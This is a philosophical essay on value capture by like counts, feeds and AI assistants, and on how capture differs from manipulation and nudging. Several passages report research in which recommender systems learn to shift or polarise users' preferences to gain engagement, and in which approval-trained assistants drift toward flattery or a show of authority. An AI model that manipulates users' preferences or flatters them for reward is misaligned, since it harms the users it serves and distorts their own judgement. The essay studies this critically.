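Many of the things people value are hard to explain. One of Nguyen's examples is the comfort of a sour cabbage casserole on a bleak day. Two people who have adopted the same metric can skip the explanation. The photographer can defend her sunset picture to a friend by pointing to its 150 likes, but she might have to take the friend to the quay to defend the rope picture.

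Nguyen uses an example from the historian Theodore Porter to show why standard measures are easy to use across different places. The English once measured land in hides, where a hide was enough land to support an average family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same everywhere, and a distant official can check it. But a king who gave each of his soldiers ten acres would leave some of them much poorer than others.

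Nguyen thinks that metrics also gain credibility from being easy to communicate. Being able to explain something is usually a sign of understanding it, so people who are easily understood may conclude that they have judged well. But when they use a metric, they may be easy to understand only because they have left so much out.

This is the least tested of his three explanations. *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024), which combined surveys, field data and experiments with a total sample of 8,101, offers indirect evidence. It found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider less private, as we would expect if part of a number's appeal lies in showing it to others, although people may also just dislike keeping records of private matters. It also found that people prefer to track what they already consider important. A runner may therefore have been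 devoted to her mileage before she had a tracker, and a survey that found tracker owners unusually keen on exercise would not show that the tracker had made them so.

A score that makes choices easy to justify gives people an incentive to cite it, but no obvious reason to believe in it. An applicant can satisfy her parents by citing a law school's rank while privately choosing the school for its immigration clinic. Perhaps people who repeat a public reason often enough start to use it in private. To test this, researchers could ask photographers to choose pictures with the like counts on display and defend each choice to a panel, then choose more pictures that nobody else would see. If the counts influenced only the choices they had to defend, the photographers would be responding to an incentive. If the counts also influenced the private choices, that would be evidence that the photographers'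 values had changed.

### What would show capture

The best evidence of value capture would be that a score still guides someone's choices after it stops bringing any reward. Nguyen describes a value-independent Twitter user who wants followers only as a means to something else, such as public influence. If followers no longer brought influence, she should lose interest in them, whereas a captured user would keep wanting more. Etkin's follow-up removed the count, but a test for capture should keep the count and remove the reward.

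Suppose a researcher asks photographers to rate a set of their own pictures before they join an image-sharing app. After a year on the app, they rate their newer pictures with the like counts hidden. The researcher then tells them that likes no longer affect who sees their work, that nobody else can see the counts, and that their accounts will close in a week. Each photographer looks at her pictures with their like counts and chooses ten to print for her own wall. If she keeps choosing pictures with more likes over pictures she rated higher, the count is guiding her choice even though likes can no longer benefit her.

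Two other explanations would remain. One is that likes may contain information, since a photographer could reasonably suspect that 150 strangers had noticed something she missed. The researcher could rule this out by assigning the counts at random and telling the photographers. Such numbers can be altered even on a real platform. In *Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media*, Toubia and Stephen raised the follower counts of Twitter users who made no money from posting. The other explanation is the effect that Chang and colleagues found, which takes only a few minutes' exposure to a number. A comparison group of photographers who had never used an app with likes would show how large that effect is. Only the counts' additional influence on long-term users would be evidence of capture, and that evidence would be stronger if those users also judged their year's work by its likes.

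The researcher could learn more from which prints the photographer chooses than from her posts. If she hung the picture of the rope on her wall, she had probably been posting sunsets for the attention they brought. If she chose whichever pictures had high counts, even when the counts were random, the score would have become her standard. If she chose sunsets regardless of the counts, and still chose them with the counts hidden, the feed may have changed her taste, rather than the count.

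## Whether a system can change values without showing a score

Suppose the photographer's app stops showing likes, followers and streaks, but the sunsets in her feed still make her own photos of the harbour look dull to her. This is not obviously value capture, because Nguyen's second condition requires an explicit expression of a value, and she has seen only pictures.

The law school rankings are little more than an order, yet they express a value explicitly. The order of a personal feed fits that part of the definition less well. The applicants all read the same list, and the magazine presented it as a verdict on the schools. A personal feed puts a picture first because this user will probably respond to it, and her friend's feed starts with something else. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) describes a Netflix homepage with a row headed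 "Top Picks for You", which refers to the viewer's taste rather than the quality of the films. The photographer might still assume that whatever comes first is best. She would then be deferring to the company, as some people defer to a friend who knows about wine, and her standard would change whenever the engineers adjusted the weights.

A hidden objective might also reach users through the people who make the content. People who post for a living soon notice which posts the ranking system gives a huge audience. Because they can see their view counts, they can be captured in the strict sense, like the newspapers Nguyen mentions that pursue clicks and pageviews over their own sense of what is newsworthy. Those newspapers' readers never see the pageviews, but they see a celebrity's divorce above a water shortage, day after day, and may come to share that sense of what matters. They pick up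 the value by example, without anyone presenting it to them explicitly.

It seems clearer to keep the term "value capture" for cases with an explicit expression and to call the others preference shifts, which are changes in users' preferences caused by what a system shows them. A preference shift could be just as serious, because someone might come to apply a crude standard to everything she does in a domain without ever reading it on a screen.

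The feed could shift the photographer's preferences by changing her opinion about whether phones take better pictures than cameras. It could also change her taste, so that she enjoys brighter colours, or her values, so that she judges a picture by whether it makes strangers stop scrolling. She could come to enjoy bright colours and still think them tacky, so evidence that her taste or opinions changed is not enough to show that her values did.

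### The control argument

A popular explanation of how apps change people starts from attention. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, finds it in many philosophical papers, popular books and policy reports, and calls it the control argument. Its supporters rarely state it in full, so he reconstructs it from four premises:

1. Conspicuous stimuli can capture attention automatically.
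2. People cannot prevent this kind of capture.
3. The persuasive design of apps, feeds and targeted ads captures attention in this way, and so controls it.
4. Losing control of one's attention over a long period is harmful.

The conclusion is that these systems harm people by repeatedly taking control of their attention. If that is right, we can explain the photographer's two years without mentioning scores, by saying that the app kept taking over her attention and filling it with sunsets.

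White accepts that people are harmed but rejects this explanation. The explanation relies on an old division in psychology between top-down attention, which people direct according to their current goals, and bottom-up attention, which bright or loud things attract regardless of those goals. Many psychologists now consider the division too simple, because where people look also depends on what they have looked for before, what rewards it brought, and their mood and motives. The same notification can therefore attract one person's attention but not another's.

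White also argues that automated influence often fails. Most of his evidence is about ads and comes from Tim Hwang's book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). When banner ads first appeared in 1994, 44% of viewers clicked on them, and today fewer than 1% do. He suspects that people have learned to ignore them. His remaining objection is that many supporters of the control argument want to criticise how people use their attention, but we can't reasonably blame a parent for staring at a phone instead of a child if the parent had no control over it.

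These objections are strong against the claim that people *cannot* prevent capture, but they don't refute a more modest argument. People can look away, but this takes some effort, and a design that requires it two hundred times a day will often capture their attention. Low click rates don't count against this argument, because someone who scrolls past forty ads without clicking may still have lost the evening to the feed.

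### Value collapse

White's own explanation draws on a 2022 lecture by Nguyen. According to the abstract, the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Value Collapse*, people who adopt very clear values become less willing to pay attention to anything outside them, as if they had nothing left to learn about what matters. White sets out the process in four steps:

1. Values drive attention.
2. Explicit values put clear boundaries on attention.
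3. Experiences that might lead someone to improve those values usually fall outside the boundaries.
4. A person in the grip of explicit values therefore has little motivation to notice what is missing from them.

The photographer is free to look at the rope on the quay, but because likes are her standard, she walks past it and misses the half hour in low sun that might have reminded her what she used to care about. UBC Philosophy's *Colloquia 2020* (2020), which announced an earlier talk by Nguyen, describes this effect of value capture, in which people cut themselves off from the experiences that would help their values develop. White emphasises that escape becomes unlikely but remains possible.

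This account works less well for a system that shows no score, because explicit values set the boundaries on attention. White's clearest examples involve likes, followers and step counts. For recommendations and ads, he proposes that small effects on each person add up across millions of people, until many associate being healthy or successful with particular products. Even if they do, "successful people own this laptop" is too vague to put clear boundaries on anyone's attention. A feed could produce the third step more directly. If it predicts that the photographer won't tap on pictures of rope, it stops showing them to her, and she misses experiences that might correct her values, whatever those values are.

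White cites experiments to support the link between values and attention. In the main one, by Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), participants learned to associate a colour with money without realising it. They then searched for a different target. The colour no longer mattered, but it still slowed them down, especially when it appeared close to the target.

This shows that a reward can keep affecting attention after it stops, which could well be true of likes. But "value" in this research means how much money a colour has earned someone. Presumably none of the participants came to see red as worth pursuing, or to judge their experience by how much of it they saw. They also learned the association without noticing, so they had no explicit value, and the experiment cannot test whether explicit values put boundaries on attention. White concedes that the experiment may conflate value with reward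 and that the laboratory task differs greatly from life online. The result also poses a problem for his case against the control argument, because the colour distracted people from something they were trying to do, which looks like a small loss of control over attention.

He also cites Berkman and colleagues (2017), who argue that attention affects self-control by determining which options a person considers at a given moment. This makes a feedback loop between attention and values plausible. A better test of value collapse would be to follow people who adopt a score and check whether, months later, they notice less of what the score leaves out.

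### Why changing the user can pay

The photographer's taste can change without anyone at the company wanting it to. Suppose her feed shows her one picture per round, either a quiet harbour scene (content A) or a saturated sunset (content B). She clicks on A with probability 0.5, however often she sees it. She clicks on B with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing raises this by 0.05, up to a maximum of 0.8.

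| Rounds | Expected clicks if the feed shows only A | Expected clicks if the feed shows only B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.2 |

(Over 20 rounds, the first nine showings of B bring 5.4 clicks as the probability climbs from 0.4 to 0.8, and the other eleven bring 8.8.)

A system that considers only the next click will choose A every time, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. A system that maximises clicks over 20 rounds will choose B, because changing her gets it many more clicks later in return for slightly fewer in the first two rounds. The short-sighted system can also change her if it happens to try B three times. She will then click on the next sunset with a probability of 0.55, and the system will choose sunsets from then on.

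Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a person whose preferences can change once, irreversibly, and a system whose reward at each step depends on the person's preferences at that step. Clicks are such a reward, since each one reflects what the user wants at the time. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, its best policy is to bring the change about. The photographer's preferences change in eight small steps rather than one, but the same comparison applies, with an average of 0.8 clicks per round after the change and 0.5 without it.

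In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one gives the system a reward of −100, because he hates it. It also converts him, so each later one gives a reward of 100. Over more than two steps, the system gets the most reward by converting him.

Planning further ahead can also prevent some kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less. A system that plans one step ahead keeps recommending it, while one that plans further ahead would account for the lost trust. But Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon guarantees a system without incentives to influence people.

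The arithmetic also doesn't show whether a change is bad. If content B were string quartets, we might say the feed had introduced her to something wonderful. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with identical numbers can make the influence look desirable. She may not even have changed, because she might always have loved sunsets and only needed to see some. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, shows that whoever decides what people are exposed to can either help them discover their tastes or mislead them about those tastes. People learn most when they try one thing at a time. If every bright picture in the feed also shows a famous place, the photographer can't tell whether she likes the colours or the places.

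The toy case also makes the photographer entirely passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to stop their opinions from drifting, and cites surveys in which users report being strategic about what they consume. Suppose she notices what is happening and skips enough sunsets that her probability of clicking never rises above 0.5. Showing her B would then bring fewer clicks than showing her A over any number of rounds, so the system would gain nothing by changing her.

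### Simulated users

Researchers have shown that software can find such strategies by trial and error, but only with simulated users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each episode, it made 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers programmed the users so that seeing content from the opposing side made them more likely to click on content from their own, an assumption loosely based on studies of social media.

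The recommender used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which bring the most reward over time. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode learning what she liked. It then showed her mostly right-wing content, which she rarely clicked on but which made her more partisan, and spent the second half showing her left-wing content. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist content to the centrist, whom it could not polarise.

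Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Researchers could test for this in a simulation by switching the effect off and retraining the system, but they cannot switch it off in real people. In their simulation, the system learned to tamper, but it earned a similar reward to a crude policy that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best. This weakens the case for a commercial incentive to tamper.

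*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the available content made easier to satisfy. The planning system achieved total engagement of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one, by moving users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Measured against the preferences users had started with, the same recommendations scored 1.99 for the short-sighted system and −0.08 for the planning system. The planning system's users were highly engaged with content that, on balance, they would not originally have wanted. The short-sighted system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less.

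These numbers depend on the simulated setting, which the researchers chose because a planning system would gain there by shifting preferences. They acknowledge that not every real setting is like that, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this sort occurs in practice. White nevertheless cites both simulations as if they had demonstrated effects on real users. Neither simulation contains anything like a value. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and represent all of them by three click probabilities.

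Many real feeds also work differently. The formula X published, for instance, adds up predictions of how a user will respond to a post now, and contains no plan for changing her. A company could still get a similar result by testing many versions of its weights for months and keeping the one with the most active users at the end.

### Experiments on real feeds

People's viewing after a recommendation is weak evidence of whether their tastes have changed. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, fitted a model to the choices of 2 million subscribers. Someone who gets a recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't. The researchers attributed 51.3% of this difference to the system picking people who were already more likely to watch, 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and 41.9% to recommendations having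 a larger effect on the people the system picked. They estimated that random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16%. So a recommender can have a large effect on behaviour mainly by helping people find what already suits them.

To detect a change in the person, researchers need to alter some people's feeds at random and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer before the 2024 election. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants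 and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more of both, but neither of these emotional effects was detectable after the experiment.

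This is good evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel without any change in the scores displayed. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the shift was small, the final survey came only a day after the experiment, and a feeling about opponents is not a value. Someone can feel colder towards the other party and still think its supporters deserve fair treatment. The experiment also gives little reason to think a company profits from such shifts, because neither treatment significantly affected how much people posted, liked or shared, or how long they stayed.

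*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the platform's own feed rather than the unusual one tested with the extension. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

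A plausible explanation for the difference between the two groups is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they turned it off. The feed's effect could therefore persist through the accounts they followed, even if their values had not lastingly changed. Of the study's outcomes, policy priorities come closest to values because they concern what people think matters most. But someone may give crime a higher priority only because she now believes there is more of it.

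Other large experiments found little or no effect. During the 2020 election, as Piccardi and colleagues recount, researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, or changed how much they saw from like-minded sources, and found no evidence of an effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on their policy views.

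None of these experiments could detect influence that spreads through creators. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so journalists and photographers had no reason to change what they made. To test for this influence, researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole community and compare it with similar communities. They would also need different survey questions, because questions about immigration or the other party measure opinions and feelings, and wouldn't reveal that a photographer had stopped caring about rope.

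### AI assistants

An AI assistant can put a value into words, so it is a better candidate for causing value capture, in Nguyen's sense, than a feed without scores. Suppose a man asks an assistant what he owes a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and it replies that healthy friendships are reciprocal. The reply states a value explicitly and in simplified form. If he starts to judge all his friendships by that standard, without asking whether it suits a friend who is depressed or has a new baby, he meets all three conditions even though the assistant gave him no number.

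The best-known early experiment tested whether a writing assistant could change people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) report in *Autonomy by Design* that these people were more likely to argue for the assistant's side in their posts and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it did not.

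Buijsman and colleagues fear that many such changes could add up to an inauthentic shift in values. They think a person must at least be able to notice a change in her values, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees the world and acts. They also cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), in which people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI system kept making errors in line with its bias when they did a second task without it. However, neither an error about an image nor an opinion about social media is a value. Buijsman and colleagues say that they are postulating the long-term change. They rely partly on Kasirzadeh and Evans, but don't mention that the users in that study were simulated.

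The clearest test so far suggests that gradual influence may be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The open conversation was devoted to the policy, so exposure was not equal, but the result still counts against the assumption that small, unnoticed nudges reliably accumulate.

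Assistants may still be able to capture people's values. People can be captured even by a value they adopt knowingly, so open conversation could be the more important route. Conversation may also affect values differently from opinions about economic policy. Many people have already heard the arguments about such policies, but someone who wonders whether her marriage is good may have no settled standard and may be glad to be given one.

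In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that an exchange might distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead to value judgements that were not really the user's own, or lead to actions that conflicted with the user's values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common when people talked about relationships or how to live. In some, Claude passed definitive moral judgement on a partner or relative. In others, it wrote whole personal messages, which users apparently sent word for word.

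These figures measure potential rather than actual change, because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand or how they lived afterwards. A woman who asks whether her sister is toxic, and accepts the answer that she is, may have decided that months ago. Still, so many people use these assistants that a rate below one in a thousand can mean a large number of people.

The study also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Companies train assistants partly on people's approval, and Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people usually give this approval after reading a response that may already have influenced them. Training can therefore reward flattery or a show of authority.

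They illustrate the danger with an invented user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to help her order fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of how the assistant changed her, although she might have been horrified by the change when she first asked for its help.

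## How value capture differs from persuasion, manipulation and nudging

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but on most of their accounts, a person's values can be captured without anyone manipulating her. Alice's friends might say that her assistant manipulated her, and people often say the same about feeds and like counts. Whether they are right depends on which account of manipulation is correct.

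### Persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion means offering someone reasons, such as evidence or an argument, and letting their assessment of those reasons determine the result. Suppose a friend wants the photographer to buy a tripod. He shows her two of her own harbour pictures and points out that the blurred one had an exposure of half a second. She can check this, think about the price and say no. He is open about his aim. He may still be wrong, since rational persuasion can spread an honest mistake.

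Much harmless influence is not rational persuasion. The friend who talked Nguyen into jazz, for example, relied partly on her enthusiasm, which isn't an argument. So not being rational persuasion isn't enough to make an influence manipulative.

*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (2021) defines coercion as removing someone's meaningful options, or making an offer they can't refuse, without interfering with their reasoning. By this definition, few recommender systems coerce anyone. Spotify users, for example, don't have to play the songs it recommends.

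### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. The weakness may be common, such as a tendency to give vivid examples too much weight, or particular to one person. Suppose a dating service infers from a man's late-night scrolling that he is lonely, and shows him an ad for its premium subscription at one in the morning. He doesn't know why the ad appeared then, so he can't take the reason into account. If a line under the ad explained the timing, their definition would no longer count it as manipulation, even if he still paid. But a mother who uses guilt to keep her grown-up son at home also seems manipulative, even though he knows what she is doing.

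Robert Noggle's account fits the mother's case better. He treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which one person tries to put another into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, guilt out of proportion to the offence, or a fixation on a trivial detail. In his 1996 version, the influencer's own standards determine what counts as faulty. The mother therefore manipulates her son if she thinks he has nothing to feel guilty about, but not if she sincerely believes that leaving would be a betrayal, even if she is mistaken.

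Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, describes manipulators as careless about reasons. They choose a means of influence because it will get someone to believe, feel or want something, not because it will reveal a reason to that person. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require secrecy, an attempt to mislead or ill will. Klenk compares it with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar tries to pass off something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A designer might make notification badges red because red got the most taps in tests, and never ask whether the notifications are worth opening. She could be manipulating users even if most of the notifications turn out to be useful.

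Klenk also separates what a manipulator does from what happens to the victim. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Klenk imagines that she really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how he came by it. If instead he had got the false belief from a bad dream, the killing would have been just as terrible, but nobody would have manipulated him. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. He thinks technology can leave people manipulated too, because it can enable an injustice without having intentions.

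This makes the account depend on what people owe each other. If app users have a right to influence that shows them reasons, the red badge violates that right. If they have no such right, a critic would have to identify another injustice. Klenk considers awkward cases, such as sulking to get a partner's attention or flirting, and answers that the injustice can be slight. Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, argues instead that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so. If Cohen is right, proving that an app manipulates people would not settle whether its makers should change it.

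### What nudging does to autonomy

A nudge shapes the circumstances of a choice in a way that, according to behavioural psychology, will affect what people do, but it doesn't force them. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, concentrates on nudges meant to benefit the person nudged. For example, people tend to stick with the default option and to save too little for retirement, so an employer can enrol all staff in a pension scheme and let them tick a box to leave. Many more of them will then save enough. (Enoch assumes that nudges work, though he notes that researchers dispute this.)

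The employer can announce all this openly, and anyone can easily opt out. Enoch still thinks the nudge doesn't fully treat people as autonomous. To explain why, he distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say over what you do, from non-alienation, which is living in line with your deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to dessert has the final say but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, the dieter keeps to his diet but no longer has the final say over what he eats.

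Enoch then imagines himself in a cafeteria. He keeps kosher, but bacon tempts him. The owner knows that people tend to choose food at eye level, so she puts the bacon lower down, and he doesn't take it. He could easily have reached for it, so he has kept his sovereignty, and he has stayed true to his commitments. But the two are no longer connected in the right way. His choice and his commitment to keeping kosher don't fully explain why he didn't take the bacon, because a good part of the explanation is where the owner put it. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke. To be fully autonomous, a person must live by her commitments *because* the choice was hers.

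On Enoch's account, a nudge can damage autonomy without exploiting any weakness. He describes someone who brings up holiday plans only after a good dinner, knowing his partner will be more willing to give way then. She may usually be too stubborn about holidays, in which case she reasons better after dinner. He thinks the timing arguably still reduces her autonomy. Since he also regards nudges as a kind of manipulation, he can't accept that manipulation requires secrecy or that it requires exploiting a weakness.

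A feed resembles a cafeteria where software rearranges the counter for each customer after every bite. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* calls this "hypernudging" and considers it a fair reason to worry about manipulation. Enoch's account supports that worry less clearly. He lists a counter that its owner arranged purely for profit among the many ordinary influences on a person's self-control, along with a colleague's kind word and the temperature of the room. A company that orders posts by expected viewing time also does so for profit, but it profits by influencing what each viewer does next.

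Value capture poses a different problem for Enoch, because he judges a choice by the commitments the person has when she makes it. The photographer posted a sunset today because she chose to, and she cares about likes. That explanation leaves out nothing important about today, so her choice seems fully autonomous, although she came to care about likes through two years on the app. Enoch acknowledges in a footnote that deep commitments change, and that some of these changes may involve a loss of autonomy, but he sets the topic aside. His account covers interference with a choice better than a change in the standard by which someone chooses.

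### Aims, secrecy, reasoning and lasting values

The table lists only what each kind of influence requires. Particular cases may involve more.

| | Must an influencer have an aim? | Must it be hidden? | Must it bypass or misdirect reasoning? | What does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Yes | No | No, it relies on reasoning | An act, a belief or a value |
| Manipulation as hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by exploiting a weakness | Usually a decision |
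| Manipulation as trickery (Noggle) | Yes | No, though most tricks are | Yes, through a faulty mental state | A belief, desire or emotion |
| Manipulation as carelessness (Klenk) | Yes, but not a hostile one | No | No | A belief, feeling or desire |
| Nudging (Enoch) | Yes | No | No, though it often does | Usually one choice |
| Value capture (Nguyen) | No | No | No | A value that governs a domain |

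Nguyen's three conditions describe what happens to a person and don't mention anyone who causes it. The magazine that ranks law schools presumably wanted readers, and its editors didn't need any view about what applicants should value. The ranking had to be public to capture any applicants, but applicants can easily fail to notice how much a ranking affects them, so part of the process may still be hidden.

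Value capture doesn't require bad reasoning either. The academic who lives by his citations may reason flawlessly about which journal will bring him the most. If someone pointed out an error in his calculations, he would correct it and go on pursuing citations. The lonely man with the dating ad, by contrast, might cancel his subscription as soon as he learned about the timing.

### Capture with and without manipulation

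Suppose a fitness company advertises that its app's streaks will get you out of bed when your willpower won't. A woman recognises herself in this and subscribes. A year later she goes running with a fever to save her streak, because she now takes being fit to mean keeping an unbroken streak. Her values have been captured, although the company told her what it was selling and exploited only the weakness she had asked it to work on. The app might still count as manipulative on Noggle's account. If the designers think nobody should run with a fever, but send reminders meant to make her ashamed of stopping, they are trying to cause a feeling they consider misplaced.

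Klenk's account is harder to apply to her. The company chose streaks because they work, which seems careless about reasons, but she was looking for something that works, and the ad gave her an honest reason to buy it. The app less clearly shows her a reason to run on a particular morning. On Enoch's account, her decision to subscribe helps explain why she gets up, so her commitments are still connected to her say, at least while she is running to get fit.

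Engineers tune a video feed without visible counts to viewing time and never consider what users value. A student watches it until three in the morning, and after a year of this he finds slow films unbearable. This is a preference shift, not value capture. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) argues that standard accounts of manipulation can't support a charge of manipulation in many cases of algorithmic curation, because they presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude that nobody can identify. Klenk's account supports the charge more easily, because the engineers kept each change that made people watch for longer and never asked whether it gave anyone a reason to. But they chose those means to keep the student watching, not to change his taste in films. Whether the change in taste also counts as manipulated depends on whether an injustice explains it.

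Graff prefers to criticise such feeds without the concept of manipulation. According to *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, the feeds often make people act on things that aren't reasons, or on reasons isolated from their wider commitments and life plans, and so wrongfully put their autonomy at risk. This describes the student at three in the morning well, but the photographer less well, because likes are no longer isolated from her commitments. Her weekend plans, the lens she is saving for and her idea of a good picture all depend on likes.

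Rational persuasion can also lead to value capture. Suppose a head teacher reads a book arguing that exam results predict pupils' later earnings better than anything else a school can measure. The author states the evidence fairly and admits the exceptions. The head is convinced, and within two years she judges every lesson, trip and school play by its effect on results. No one tricked or nudged her. The argument supported giving exam results more weight, which she could have done while still using them as a controlled proxy. She went beyond the argument when she stopped asking what else a school is for.

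Manipulation can also leave values unchanged. Before a council election, a consultant uses fake accounts to spread a story that one candidate takes bribes. Voters who hate corruption turn against her. Under all three theories of manipulation, he has manipulated them, but he has not changed what they care about. His plan works only because they still care about honesty. Iago relies on Othello's values in the same way.

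Sometimes manipulation causes the capture. Suppose the photographer's app secretly shows every newcomer's first ten pictures to a huge audience, so they get many likes, and shows later pictures to an audience of normal size. She thinks she has a gift and is losing it, and spends the next two years trying to get as many likes as she did at first. The company has hidden its influence, exploited her hopes and given her a false belief about her talent.

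Of the accounts of manipulation, Klenk's comes closest to value capture, because companies have commercial reasons to choose scores by how well they bring people back, whether or not those scores show anyone what is worth doing. But manipulation in Klenk's sense and value capture can each occur without the other, because Klenk's test concerns how someone chose a means of influence, while Nguyen's conditions concern its effect on people. Governments came to care about their rank in the Human Development Index despite its own committee's warnings. It is hard to call the committee careless about reasons, unless it chose a ranking over a fuller set of figures just because governments would react to a ranking. Conversely, a careless company may capture nobody, if its users glance at the counts and forget them.

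### The dispute over inauthentic value shifts

Some philosophers think that a change in someone's values can be objectionable even without a manipulator. Buijsman and colleagues, who worry that AI systems may shift people's values without their noticing, at first called such shifts an especially worrying type of manipulation. In 2025 they pointed out that most accounts of manipulation concentrate on single actions, where the damage is easier to repair. A doctor who has become worse at reading scans because of an AI system may recover her skill when the hospital removes the system. She is less likely to notice a shift in her values, and her new values may compete with the old ones when she tries to go back. If many people's values shifted in this way, it would be hard to tell which of their values were authentic.

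The philosopher Ron Aboodi replied in a commentary, *Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision-Support?* (2025). Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) summarise its two objections in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*. The first is that these shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation, but not in their own right. The second is that concern about inauthenticity and autonomy is unique to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. They answer that an unnoticed shift can alienate people from their own identity, and that designers of AI systems need to take account of this. Their subtitle, *More than Manipulation*, is a stronger claim than they made in their original paper.

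To assess the first objection, we need a case without a manipulator. Suppose a hospital buys software that suggests when each patient can go home. The vendor tests it carefully and explains every suggestion. A nurse used to judge her shifts by whether her patients felt looked after. Three years later she judges them by whether enough beds came free, and she hasn't noticed the change. If Aboodi is right, we can object to the effects on her patients, but not to the inauthenticity of her new standard. Buijsman and colleagues would add that she has lost the chance to ask whether the standard fits the kind of nurse she is.

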